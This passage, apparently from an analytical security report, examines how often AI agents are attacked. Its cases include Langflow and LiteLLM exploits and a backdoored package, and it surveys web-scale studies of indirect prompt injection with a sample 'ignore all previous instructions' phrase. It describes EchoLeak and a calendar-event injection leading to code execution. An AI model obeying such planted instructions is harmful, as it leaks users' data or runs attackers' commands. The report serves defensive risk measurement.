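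### Confirmed attacks on agent software

Agents run on ordinary programs, and flaws in those programs can get CVE identifiers and KEV entries. Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents from ready-made components, has at least three KEV entries. The earliest, CVE-2025-3248, dates from May 2025 and has a CVSS score of 9.8, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw Added to CISA KEV List Amid Ongoing Exploitation Evidence*. A second, CVE-2026-55255, followed in July 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026). The third, CVE-2026-9198, was added in August. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that it could let an attacker run code without logging in by chaining several of Langflow's functions.

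LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from agents to language models, has at least two entries in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities* describes one, a command injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.7. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (September 2026) covers the other, which was one of seven additions. n8n, a workflow tool also used to build agents, has an entry from 11 March 2026 for a flaw that SignalSec lists with a score of 9.9.

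That makes at least five entries for agent software in 2026. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions of all kinds between 1 January and 27 November, so these five are about 1.5%. Microsoft's products had 41. The catalogue grew 45% faster than in the same period of 2025, but the number of additions also depends on what defenders detect and how CISA works, so this doesn't show that attacks rose by 45%.

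Attackers have also exploited agent software that was missing from the catalogue. Flowise, another tool for building agents, has a flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-59528* (2026), a record from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the flaw as exploited from April 2026 but not yet in CISA's catalogue. The record dates from June, relies on one public report, and gives that evidence a confidence of 0.70. In September, Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reported attacks on another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0768, which lets attackers run Python code without logging in.

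In the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, the attacker changed the software before users installed it. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* traces the attack to a compromised build set-up for Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. The attacker used it to obtain the token for publishing LiteLLM releases, then uploaded two versions with a backdoor to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. A backdoored version was available for three hours, during which there were nearly 47,000 downloads. Many other agent frameworks depend on LiteLLM, so a developer could install it without choosing it directly.

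The number of victims could be well below 47,000 or, less probably, above it. A company's automated build system may download the same package dozens of times, and some machines may never run what they download, but a company can also copy one download to many machines. At least some organisations were affected, since Claw Times's summary of OWASP's incident round-up for early 2026 lists a breach involving LiteLLM and the data supplier Mercor that reached AI research laboratories.

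Attackers have also published malicious tools. Help Net Security describes postmark-mcp, a package that let agents use an email service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. Its author released fifteen clean versions, which built trust, and then added one line of code that stole data. Researchers called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

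### Conventional flaws and attacks through text

None of these attacks relied on a language model misinterpreting its input. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular explained in The Stack's *langflow instances are getting exploited again* that Langflow's login is off by default, so an attacker can take over the whole machine with a single request. The same request would work with no model connected.

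If the company in the email assistant example had built its assistant on Langflow and left the server open to the internet, an attacker could take over the server and probably find the mailbox credentials there. Making the employee approve outgoing messages would not help, because the attacker could read the mailbox without going through the assistant. Installing Langflow's update would stop that attack, but not one that uses hidden instructions in an email from a stranger.

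The two threats therefore need separate likelihood estimates. The KEV entries are good evidence that attackers look for exposed agent servers, but they do not show how often anyone plants instructions in email. A team that counts every case as an "attack on agents" could wrongly raise its estimate for prompt injection.

Some flaws fall between the two groups. Help Net Security describes one in the coding tool Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, that lets an attacker tamper with the environment in which the agent runs commands, so that commands the user has already approved as safe carry out the attacker's instructions. Another, in OpenAI's Codex CLI, allowed the agent's own output to change the limits of its sandbox. Both have CVE identifiers, so defenders could record attacks on them in the usual way, but Help Net Security doesn't report any.

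The number of disclosed flaws in a project is a poor measure of how often it is attacked. In OWASP's survey of agent projects, n8n had the most security advisories, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22. A project can have many advisories because its code is weak, because many researchers examine it, or because its maintainers publish every flaw they find.

### Prompt injection on the open web

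The best field data on prompt injection comes from web pages, which researchers can search without anyone's permission. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts for text addressed to AI systems, using the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It found prompt injections on 9,681 pages, or about eight per million addresses.

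Khodayari and colleagues then added pages from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet, to collect a wider range of examples. The full collection has 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Dividing this total by 1.2 billion would overstate how common injections are, because the added pages came from targeted searches.

The researchers sorted the injections by apparent purpose. Some have more than one, so the counts add up to more than the total.

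| Apparent purpose | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | Produce random or endlessly repeated text |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
| Identifying bots | 3,096 | If you are an AI, include a certain word in your answer |
| Overriding instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | Ignore all previous instructions |
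| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Stealing data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt or other secrets |

Of the 15,387 cases, 13 were attempts to steal data, and nine of those sought only the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Another 157 were attempts to trigger commands, such as deleting files or database tables. Many of the rest came from website owners who wanted to keep AI systems away from their content. A company that used the total as its number of attacks would overstate that number, because the total includes copyright notices.

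The total also overstates how many people are writing injections. Grouping near-identical texts left only 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of all cases. The most common template appeared 3,504 times. About 66% of pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection at that time. The total therefore mostly measures existing text, while estimating likelihood requires the number of new attempts in a given period.

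To test whether models follow these instructions, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML, the server's full response, and a snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. Models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed-source ones.

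Models followed injected instructions 3.9% of the time when the page was given as plain text and 1.1% when it was given as HTML. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that HTML shows that the text is in a hidden part of the page, whereas plain text makes it look like normal content. Errors account for part of HTML's apparent safety. About a fifth of the HTML runs produced an error, usually because the page was too long for the model. In six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

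These rates cannot serve as a probability of harm. The models had no tools, so obeying an instruction might only mean switching to German. The sample also included each distinct text only once, so a template that appears on thousands of pages counted the same as one on a single page.

Google published a similar search of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its researchers first looked for common phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of the matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each suspicious text, and people reviewed the results. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to deter AI systems. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and some told agents to delete all files on the user's machine. Google thought the destructive text it examined was unlikely to work, and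 it found no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

Google also repeated the search on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the totals, so the increase could be from 25 to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 2,500 to 3,300. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported the findings and described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps. The traps may be increasing, but at eight pages per million they are still rare.

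Neither study observed a real agent reading one of these pages, so the share of injections that did harm is unknown. The rate per page isn't enough to estimate exposure either, because agents don't browse at random. A browser agent that opened 10,000 randomly chosen pages a year would meet an injected one about once in 12 years. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites and higher ones in categories such as job listings and shopping, where people may well send an agent.

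The web data is even less informative about the email assistant. Text on a public page can reach any AI system that reads the page, while an email goes to a chosen target. An attacker who wants a particular company's merger plans has no reason to publish the attack where researchers can find it. Barracuda's phishing analysis shows that hidden instructions arrive by email but gives no rate. No developer of a widely used email or browser agent appears to have published both how many injected messages its agents read and how many of those messages worked.

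### Why so few attacks enter the record

If an attacker did steal a contract through the email assistant, the theft would probably not lead to a KEV entry. First, the flaw needs a CVE identifier. Vendors often don't request one for a flaw in a hosted service, because they can fix it on their own servers and customers have nothing to install, though EchoLeak did get one. Second, someone needs reliable evidence of exploitation. CISA defines exploitation as the use of malicious code, and it is unclear whether an email in plain English would qualify. Third, there must be a clear remedy, and developers often have no complete fix for prompt injection.

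EPSS would also miss the theft because it scores only published CVEs. Its training data comes from sensors that detect attacks on software, and these may not distinguish an email asking an assistant to forward a file from normal mail.

The company might never notice, because the assistant would send the contract from the employee's own account, using permissions it already had. To identify the cause, an investigator would need a log of what the assistant read before it acted, and the attacker's message might be gone by then. Web injections can disappear too. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, about 34% of the injections in the pages' HTML elements were gone. A malicious site can also show its instructions only to certain AI agents and send ordinary text to everyone else, including the crawlers researchers rely on.

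Flaws that do get a CVE may now receive less analysis. In April 2026 NIST stopped fully analysing every CVE in the National Vulnerability Database. It now prioritises flaws in the KEV catalogue, in software used by the federal government, and in software it classes as critical. A flaw in a new agent framework may belong to none of these groups. The database would still list it, but possibly without a severity score or a list of affected products from NIST. An AIVSS assessor would then have to use the vendor's CVSS score or calculate one.

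The priority for KEV entries also creates a circular problem, because evidence of an attack brings a flaw more analysis, but defenders are less likely to look for attacks on a flaw that nobody has analysed. CISA (2026) announced in June that federal agencies must also use KEV status to set their patching priorities, along with how exposed a system is, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them.

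Companies that discover an attack often have no duty to publish it. Some must tell an authority, and Help Net Security lists four deadlines:

- four hours for major incidents under DORA, the EU's rules for the financial sector
- 24 hours for an early warning under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors
- 72 hours for incidents with frontier models under New York's RAISE Act
- 15 days under California's SB 53, which also concerns frontier models

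These duties could eventually supply better data, but they leave large gaps. The two American laws apply to developers of the most advanced models, so they would not normally cover a company whose email assistant leaks a contract. The European rules cover only certain sectors and more serious incidents. The reports go to authorities, so other defenders can learn from them only if the authorities publish counts and separate agent attacks from the rest. Even complete reporting would leave out most failed attempts.

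The number of agents in use is just as hard to find. Employees often adopt AI tools without telling their employer, and Help Net Security cites IBM data showing that only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting this. A company can't report how many of its agents went a year without an attack unless it knows how many it has.

### Confirmed cases without rates

Attackers have exploited Langflow, LiteLLM and n8n, and the LiteLLM backdoor reached real users, so the claim that agents have "no confirmed exploit data" is false. It is closer to true for prompt injection, where the public record has many attempts but few confirmed thefts. For both kinds of attack, the record lacks a success rate, meaning the number of successful attacks divided by the number of agents or attempts.

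MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, uses labels to separate real attacks from research. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if testers have shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The labels could help an analyst choose a value for exploit maturity. But one incident is enough for "realized", so a technique that attackers used once in 2024 can have the same label as one they use every day.

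A small example shows why this matters for ranking. Suppose investigators confirm 20 thefts through email assistants in one year and five through browser agents. The email threat looks four times as likely. The ranking changes once the number of agents is known:

| | Email assistants | Browser agents |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed thefts in the year | 20 | 5 |
| Agents in use | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Thefts per agent per year | 0.02% | 0.5% |

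A company with one email assistant and one browser agent should expect theft through the browser agent 25 times as often as through the email assistant, if its agents are typical. If there were instead 1,000 email assistants and 100,000 browser agents, the same 25 cases would give a rate of 2% for email assistants and 0.005% for browser agents. Theft through the email assistant would then be 400 times as likely as theft through the browser agent.

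Trends can mislead in the same way. If thefts through email assistants doubled to 40 the next year while the number of assistants grew from 100,000 to 400,000, the rate per assistant would fall by half. The average company would be safer, even though news reports would show twice as many attacks.

The number of agents is still not enough to explain a rate, because it doesn't show how many attacks failed. Twenty thefts could come from 400 attempts with a 5% success rate or from 40,000 attempts with a 0.05% success rate. The losses so far are the same, but future losses could differ. In the first case, attackers have made few attempts, and a hundredfold increase would bring 2,000 thefts if the success rate stayed the same. In the second, they already try often and almost always fail.

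Censys put the number of Langflow servers exposed to the internet at about 7,000, according to The Stack. This is the closest thing to a published denominator for calculating how often agent software is compromised. If attackers had taken over 70 of those servers in a year, the rate would be about 1%, but there is no count of compromised servers. The figure also excludes servers behind a firewall, so the rate would not apply to a company that keeps Langflow on its internal network.

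Confirmed cases can be used to calculate a minimum rate of theft but not a maximum, because the number of unnoticed thefts is unknown. If 20 thefts were confirmed in a year and no more than 100,000 email assistants were in use, the average rate was at least 0.02% a year. If companies detected only one theft in ten, the true rate would be at least 0.2%, and if they detected one in a hundred, it would be at least 2%.

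## Expert votes, rater agreement and incident counts

Confirmed cases can't show which threats are most common, so organisations that publish rankings rely mainly on expert opinion. In 2026 OWASP combined an expert vote with a count of recorded incidents for the first time. The two results differed sharply for prompt injection, which is the main threat to the email assistant.

### How OWASP ranked the risks

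OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the risks of software built on large language models (LLMs). OWASP (2026) published the latest edition in early August and credits hundreds of experts with developing it. Earlier editions relied on judgement alone. For this one, according to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Automatic classifiers then identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort, and the other 1,075, about 14%, had too little to use.

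The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project leaders gave the vote more weight because they didn't want a single noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgement. They considered a quarter enough to move a risk up or down when the vote and the incident data differ widely.

| Risk | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
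| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Some categories also changed meaning between the two editions. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that prompt injection now covers instructions hidden in images, audio and video, and that hidden context exposure replaced the narrower "system prompt leakage". Improper output handling, which concerns software that uses a model's output without checking it, fell five places although its scope grew. Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, thinks it fell because other risks became more urgent. The list ranks risks only against each other, so a risk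 can drop in rank even if it has grown.

### What the incident count contains

Many of the 6,639 records may not be incidents, meaning harmful events that have happened. An entry in a vulnerability database usually describes a discovered weakness that attackers may never have used. A database of AI harm records events, but many may involve no attacker.

The mix of sources can affect the ranking. Vulnerability databases rarely list a model's wrong answers because there is usually no specific flaw to patch, so most misinformation records probably come from the harm database. Suppose that database supplied 2,000 records and 40% of them, or 800, concerned misinformation. If the project had found twice as many harm reports with the same share of misinformation, it would have counted 1,600 cases, and misinformation could have ranked higher even if models misled people no more often.

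The total covers all kinds of LLM applications, including chatbots that take no actions, so it is not a count of attacks on agents. OWASP has a separate Top 10 for agents, first published in December 2025. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers models used as components in applications, while the agent list covers models that act through tools and keep a memory.

Excessive agency, the category closest to agents, applies when an application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it should. But agent incidents can also appear under other categories, such as misinformation if an agent acts on a false answer. Finding the agents' share would require recording whether the system in each case could take actions. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index of more than 7,000 entries, maps every entry to both OWASP lists, so the mapping alone may not separate agents from chatbots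 either.

### Where the vote and the record disagree

Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, a gap that Invicti calls the widest on the list.

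Accounts differ on where the expert vote and the incident record agreed most closely. OWASP's September announcement (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity as saying that the agreement is clearest on excessive agency. Infosecurity Magazine reports a close match for sensitive information disclosure, and Invicti names excessive agency in one place and sensitive information disclosure in another. Agreement gives more support than a vote alone, but the vote and the record are not fully independent, because voters read about the same publicised failures that end up in the databases.

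The final order depends heavily on the weights. As an illustration, suppose prompt injection was 1st in the vote and 11th in the record, while misinformation was 9th and 2nd. Averaging the places with OWASP's weights gives:

prompt injection: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

misinformation: 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25

Prompt injection ranks well ahead of misinformation. The two would tie if the vote had a weight of about 53%, and misinformation would rank higher at any lower weight. Incident data can't determine the right weight, because the choice depends on how much the project trusts each source.

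OWASP probably didn't average places in this way. If sensitive information disclosure was about 2nd in both the vote and the record, its average would be about 2, which would have put it ahead of prompt injection. A method that uses the size of each lead could produce the published order. For example, each risk could get a score from 0 to 1 for votes, weighted 75%, and another for incidents, weighted 25%. If prompt injection scored 1.0 for votes and 0 for incidents, its total would be 0.75. Sensitive information disclosure, with 0.8 and 0.5, would total 0.725 and come second. Prompt injection's first place would then depend on how far ahead it was in the vote.

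The voters may also have influenced each other. Prompt injection had already topped the earlier editions, and a practitioner who has used those lists at work is likely to think of it when voting. Some of the people involved have a commercial interest in the subject. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is…*, points out that Steve Wilson, who co-led the project, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam, and advises readers to consider both roles. Hundreds of votes therefore carry less information than hundreds of independent estimates would, though neither point shows that the vote is wrong.

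### Testing the "defense effect"

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". It concludes that the public count understates the risk.

There is good evidence that some teams work hard on the problem. OpenAI retrained its browser agent against newly discovered attacks, and new models usually resist old attacks better than earlier models did. But OWASP's explanation for the low count refers to "mature teams", and public databases also cover products from less careful ones. If strong defences were the main reason for the low count, those databases should still contain successful attacks on poorly defended products. Invicti describes injection through images, audio and video as mostly undefended.

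It is less clear that the defences stop enough attacks to explain the gap. In attack tests, most single attempts fail, but attackers who can keep trying succeed much more often. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, more attacks should get through over time, unless other parts of the system stop them or few people attack.

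The weakest step in the argument is the one from strong defence to few database entries. Vulnerability databases accept flaws that researchers demonstrate, even without a successful attack on a real victim. Teams that work hard on prompt injection should find more such flaws, which should add some entries. Many of the flaws may still stay out of the databases because vendors fix hosted products without requesting a CVE identifier, but that gap in reporting wouldn't show how well the defences work.

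Even if the whole explanation is correct, the conclusion depends on which risk OWASP means. Suppose an email assistant would suffer 20 thefts a year without protection, and a filter stops 19 of them. The company's risk with the filter in place is one theft a year, which a complete record would show correctly. The record would understate only the risk the company would face if it removed the filter. The 20 thefts expected without protection are a reason to keep the filter, but a second filter could prevent at most one more theft a year. A company can't use a ranking to decide whether to spend more unless it knows which of the two risks the ranking measures.

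The argument also makes the high ranking hard to refute. Many recorded injections would suggest a serious risk, but so would a low count, because defenders may be preventing attacks. The same argument could justify a high rank for almost any entry. Developers have spent decades learning to check untrusted output, for instance, but OWASP placed improper output handling last. To be testable, the "defense effect" needs a prediction that could turn out false.

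### Other reasons for a low count

An attack has to pass through several stages before it adds to the count:

recorded injections = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone notices and publishes × share filed under injection

Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts in a year and 1% succeed. If victims notice and publish 10% of the successes, and the classifier files half of those under injection, the database gains five records. Without the defences, 10% of attempts might have succeeded, and the database would have gained 50 records. But a tenfold drop in the number of attempts, or in the share of successes that victims notice, would also reduce 50 records to five. Readers can't tell from the total alone which of these caused the drop.

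Khodayari and colleagues searched the open web for injections and found that hardly any tried to steal data, which suggests that there are few serious attackers there. They did not search email, so the email assistant could face many more attempts.

Poor detection is also plausible, because a theft through the assistant can look like ordinary mail.

OWASP's categories overlap, so misclassification needs more attention than public discussion has given it. If a planted email makes an assistant leak a contract, the cause is prompt injection, the assistant's unnecessary permission to write to strangers is excessive agency, and the result is sensitive information disclosure. A classifier that gives each record one label can capture only one of these. Accounts from the press and victims often describe what leaked but not why, which favours the label for the result. If there were 300 records under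 each of the other two headings and a fifth of those 600 began with an injection, relabelling by cause would move 120 records to prompt injection, which could be enough to bring it into the top ten.

Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | Many blocked attempts, and far more thefts from unprotected agents | Logs of blocked attempts, and theft rates for similar agents with and without defences |
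| Few attackers | Few attempts against any agent, protected or not | Counts of malicious messages reaching real mailboxes or decoy agents |
| Poor detection | Successful attacks that nobody reported | A review of old logs, or a trial in which testers send harmless injections and count how many the company notices |
| Misclassification | Injections filed under other headings | A random sample of the 6,639 records that several people relabel by cause |

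The relabelling would be the easiest test to run because it needs no new data from companies. With a random sample of 400 records, a share of 10% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The result would apply only to incidents recorded in the databases.

Comparing protected and unprotected agents would test OWASP's explanation most directly, but companies that buy strong defences may also attract more attackers. If a bank with defences suffers as many thefts as a small shop without them, the defences could still be stopping most attacks on the bank. It would be fairer to switch a defence on for a random half of a group of similar agents and record attempts and thefts in both halves.

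The high count for misinformation also has competing explanations. Invicti takes it as a sign that practitioners underestimate the danger, because a wrong answer can now trigger actions in other systems. In its example, an assistant reports a non-existent security flaw and an engineer loses three hours. But the high count may also reflect how easily the public can notice and report wrong answers. A count also gives that false report as much weight as the theft of a merger plan. If 100 wrong answers cost $300 each and one theft costs $50,000, the theft costs more than all the wrong answers together. The voters may have been judging severity while the record measured frequency, so both could be right.

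### The AIVSS contributor survey

In December 2025, OWASP's scoring project for agents, AIVSS, surveyed contributors on how severe they considered the ten core risks in its scoring document. They rated access control violations most severe, followed closely by insecure interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation.

The survey's order differs from the order of the list in the same document, which OWASP says reflects expert-assessed severity. It also differs from the order of the worked scores.

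| Risk | Place in the document's list | Position in the survey | AIVSS score of the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 1 | Upper middle | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 2 | First | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 3 | Lower | 9.4 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 4 | Upper middle | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | 5 | Middle | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 6 | Upper middle | 8.9 |
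| Critical systems interaction | 7 | Close behind first | 9.2 |
| Supply chain | 8 | Middle | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | 9 | Lower | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 10 | Close behind first | 7.1 |

A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It is about 0.75 between the document's list and the worked scores, but only about 0.1 between the survey and either of them. The agreement between the list and the scores is weak support for the formula, because OWASP adjusted the factor ratings in the earlier version's examples to match a chosen ranking.

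The rankings differ most for goal manipulation, which is near the top of the survey but last in both the list and the scores. OWASP's separate list for agents puts the corresponding risk, goal hijacking, first.

But the survey and the worked example measure different things. Contributors judged the whole category, and OWASP attributes their concern to cases where a manipulated agent does irreversible damage to financial or safety-critical systems. The worked example is a single scenario about a chat assistant without tools, with a CVSS score of only 2.1. With the same agent factors and a CVSS score of 8.0, goal manipulation would score 9.3, the same as identity impersonation. Readers therefore can't conclude from the low score that the category is mild, or from the survey that the formula scored the scenario wrongly. To compare the two properly, OWASP would have to ask contributors to judge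 the ten scenarios it scored.

OWASP also reports that the average scores of the ten risks differed by at most 31% of the possible range. It takes the narrow spread as a sign that the risks are closely connected. But averages can also be close because contributors disagree. If half the contributors rank one risk first and another tenth, and the other half do the opposite, both risks average 5.5, although every contributor thinks they differ greatly.

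The text of the survey appendix doesn't state the number of respondents, which affects how much of the ranking could be due to chance. If respondents ranked the risks from 1 to 10, a spread of 31% is about 2.8 places. Eleven people ranking them at random would typically produce a spread of about that size, while 100 would produce only about 10%. OWASP says that contributors consistently put access control first, which random answers would not do. If few people replied, the order of the risks in the middle could still be largely chance.

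OWASP calls the survey an external validation signal, though the respondents were contributors to the project and may share the assumptions behind the formula. Their answers can show what these experts believe about severity, but not how much harm the risks have caused.

### Whether people give the same rating twice

Averaging votes can hide disagreement, but a scoring system is supposed to lead different people to the same result. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) tested this with 196 CVSS users in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*. The participants rated several metrics inconsistently for common types of vulnerability. When 59 of them rated the same vulnerabilities again in a follow-up survey, 68% gave different severity ratings.

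The follow-up result is more troubling because when one analyst changes a rating of the same description, some of the difference must come from the rating process itself. Two analysts, by contrast, can disagree because they work for different companies or picture different installations. AIVSS starts with a CVSS score, so it inherits this variation and then adds ten more ratings.

Teams that set deadlines for fixing flaws by severity band are most exposed to this noise when a flaw is near a boundary.

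Scoring systems can also conflict with each other even when each analyst applies them consistently. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Microsoft's Exploitability Index on 600 vulnerabilities from four months of Microsoft's security updates. The four systems ranked the same vulnerabilities very differently. Some conflict is expected because the systems do not all measure the same thing, but it becomes a problem when a company uses any one of them as a complete measure of risk.

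The closest test for AI agents is Aviv and colleagues' trial on payment agents. Its raters agreed on severity bands much more often than the CVSS study would suggest, perhaps because they had stricter rules and a fixed deployment. Careful instructions may help raters agree, but they can still all make the same mistake.

### Asking experts for probabilities

Experts can also estimate numbers instead of ranking threats. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) did this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which covers attackers who use AI, not attacks on agents. They built nine models of cyberattacks and divided each attack into steps. For each model, they estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the resulting harm.

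Some of the estimates came from a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The researchers also had language models act as experts. Both groups used scores from two tests of AI hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, to judge how much a model with a given score would help an attacker. The researchers then combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from its range of uncertainty and calculates the result. This produces a range of possible losses instead of a single score.

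The method would suit the email assistant because it separates the terms that a vote combines. Suppose one expert expects 20 malicious messages a year and a 0.5% success rate, while another expects 500 messages and a 4% success rate. The first expert predicts one theft in ten years, and the second predicts 20 a year. Both might vote prompt injection the top threat, and their votes would count as agreement in a ranking even though their forecasts differ by a factor of 200.

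Experts' numbers are also judgments rather than data, and the range of a group's revised estimates can be narrow because members deferred to each other. Language models that play experts add little independent evidence if they learned from the same reports. But a probability or a count can be compared with what happens later. If the company's filter catches 30 malicious messages in the first month, the first expert's estimate of 20 a year was too low.

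## Individual cases and disputes over their severity

A single well-documented case can prove that an attack is possible and can do at least the harm recorded, but it can't show how much harm a typical attack does. People also disagree about how severe a case was, even when they agree on what happened.

### EchoLeak and its two scores

EchoLeak closely resembles the attack on the email assistant. Its target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a user's mail and documents. An outsider sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asks Copilot a routine question, Copilot retrieves the email as background and follows the instructions, even if the user has not opened it. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) lists chat histories, documents and SharePoint content among the data an attacker could extract. Microsoft fixed the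 flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June as CVE-2025-32711.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (Critical) under CVSS version 3.1, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5 (High), the score that appears in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*. Both rated the attack as easy and the loss of confidentiality as high. However, Microsoft marked the scope as "changed", meaning that the harm reaches beyond the component with the flaw, and recorded a low loss of integrity, while NVD recorded unchanged scope and no loss of integrity. The difference in scope accounts for 1.1 points of the gap and the difference in integrity for the other 0.7.

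As with the email assistant's mailbox, the scope rating depends on whether the analyst counts the documents Copilot searches as part of the vulnerable system, and either choice is defensible.

Microsoft and NVD agreed on a third metric that they could easily have disputed. Both rated user interaction as "none", although Copilot reads the planted email only after the user asks it something. Changing that rating to "required" lowers both scores:

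| | No user interaction | User interaction required |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's other ratings | 9.3 (Critical) | 8.2 (High) |
| NVD's other ratings | 7.5 (High) | 6.5 (Medium) |

One flaw could therefore fall into any of three bands without anyone disputing how the attack works.

Microsoft's record also marks exploit code as unproven and an official fix as available, which lowers the score from 9.3 (Critical) to 8.1 (High). Some databases repeat only the base score. For example, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw as 9.3 and Critical.

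Nobody appears to have found an attack on a real victim. Field Effect reported no evidence of exploitation, and CISA's SSVC assessment, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "none". Both assessments date from June 2025, within days of the flaw's publication. Microsoft had already fixed the service by then, so the main uncertainty is about the months before May, when a theft could have gone unnoticed.

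The choice between 7.5 and 9.3 made little difference to customers, who had nothing to install. The user interaction rating could matter more, because other analysts may reuse it. If an analyst copied EchoLeak's ratings into Nagaraja and Bahsi's attack tree for the email assistant, the score would be 7.5 instead of 6.5.

### A calendar event that could run code

On 9 February 2026 the security company LayerX reported a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Anthropic's desktop assistant to other software. An attacker can exploit it by putting instructions in a Google Calendar event. If the user has asked Claude to manage the calendar, Claude may read the event and use an extension to run the attacker's commands on the user's computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that the flaw affected 50 extensions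 and could affect more than 10,000 active users.

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* gives the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10 and says that Anthropic had decided not to fix it for now. The security advisory *MNSA-2026-001* (2026) notes that the score was LayerX's own assessment and that the flaw had no CVE identifier. It also says that Anthropic acknowledged the findings and, according to LayerX, attributed them to the product's architecture rather than a local bug.

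According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users* (2026), the flaw lets attackers compromise "over 10,000 users' systems". That figure counts people who might be exposed, but it is easy to misread as a number of victims. No theft through the flaw appears to have been publicly reported.

The score of 10 requires generous assumptions about the attacker's position. LayerX itself writes that the attack works "under specific conditions". Under CVSS version 3.1, counting the user's request to Claude as user interaction lowers a 10.0 to 9.6. If the analyst also decides that those conditions are outside the attacker's control, the score falls to 8.3, which is High. A flaw with that score would still need prompt attention if the vendor accepted it as one.

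According to CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), Anthropic did not contest the facts. The argument was over whether AI vendors should ship secure products or leave customers' security chiefs to change the settings to suit their business.

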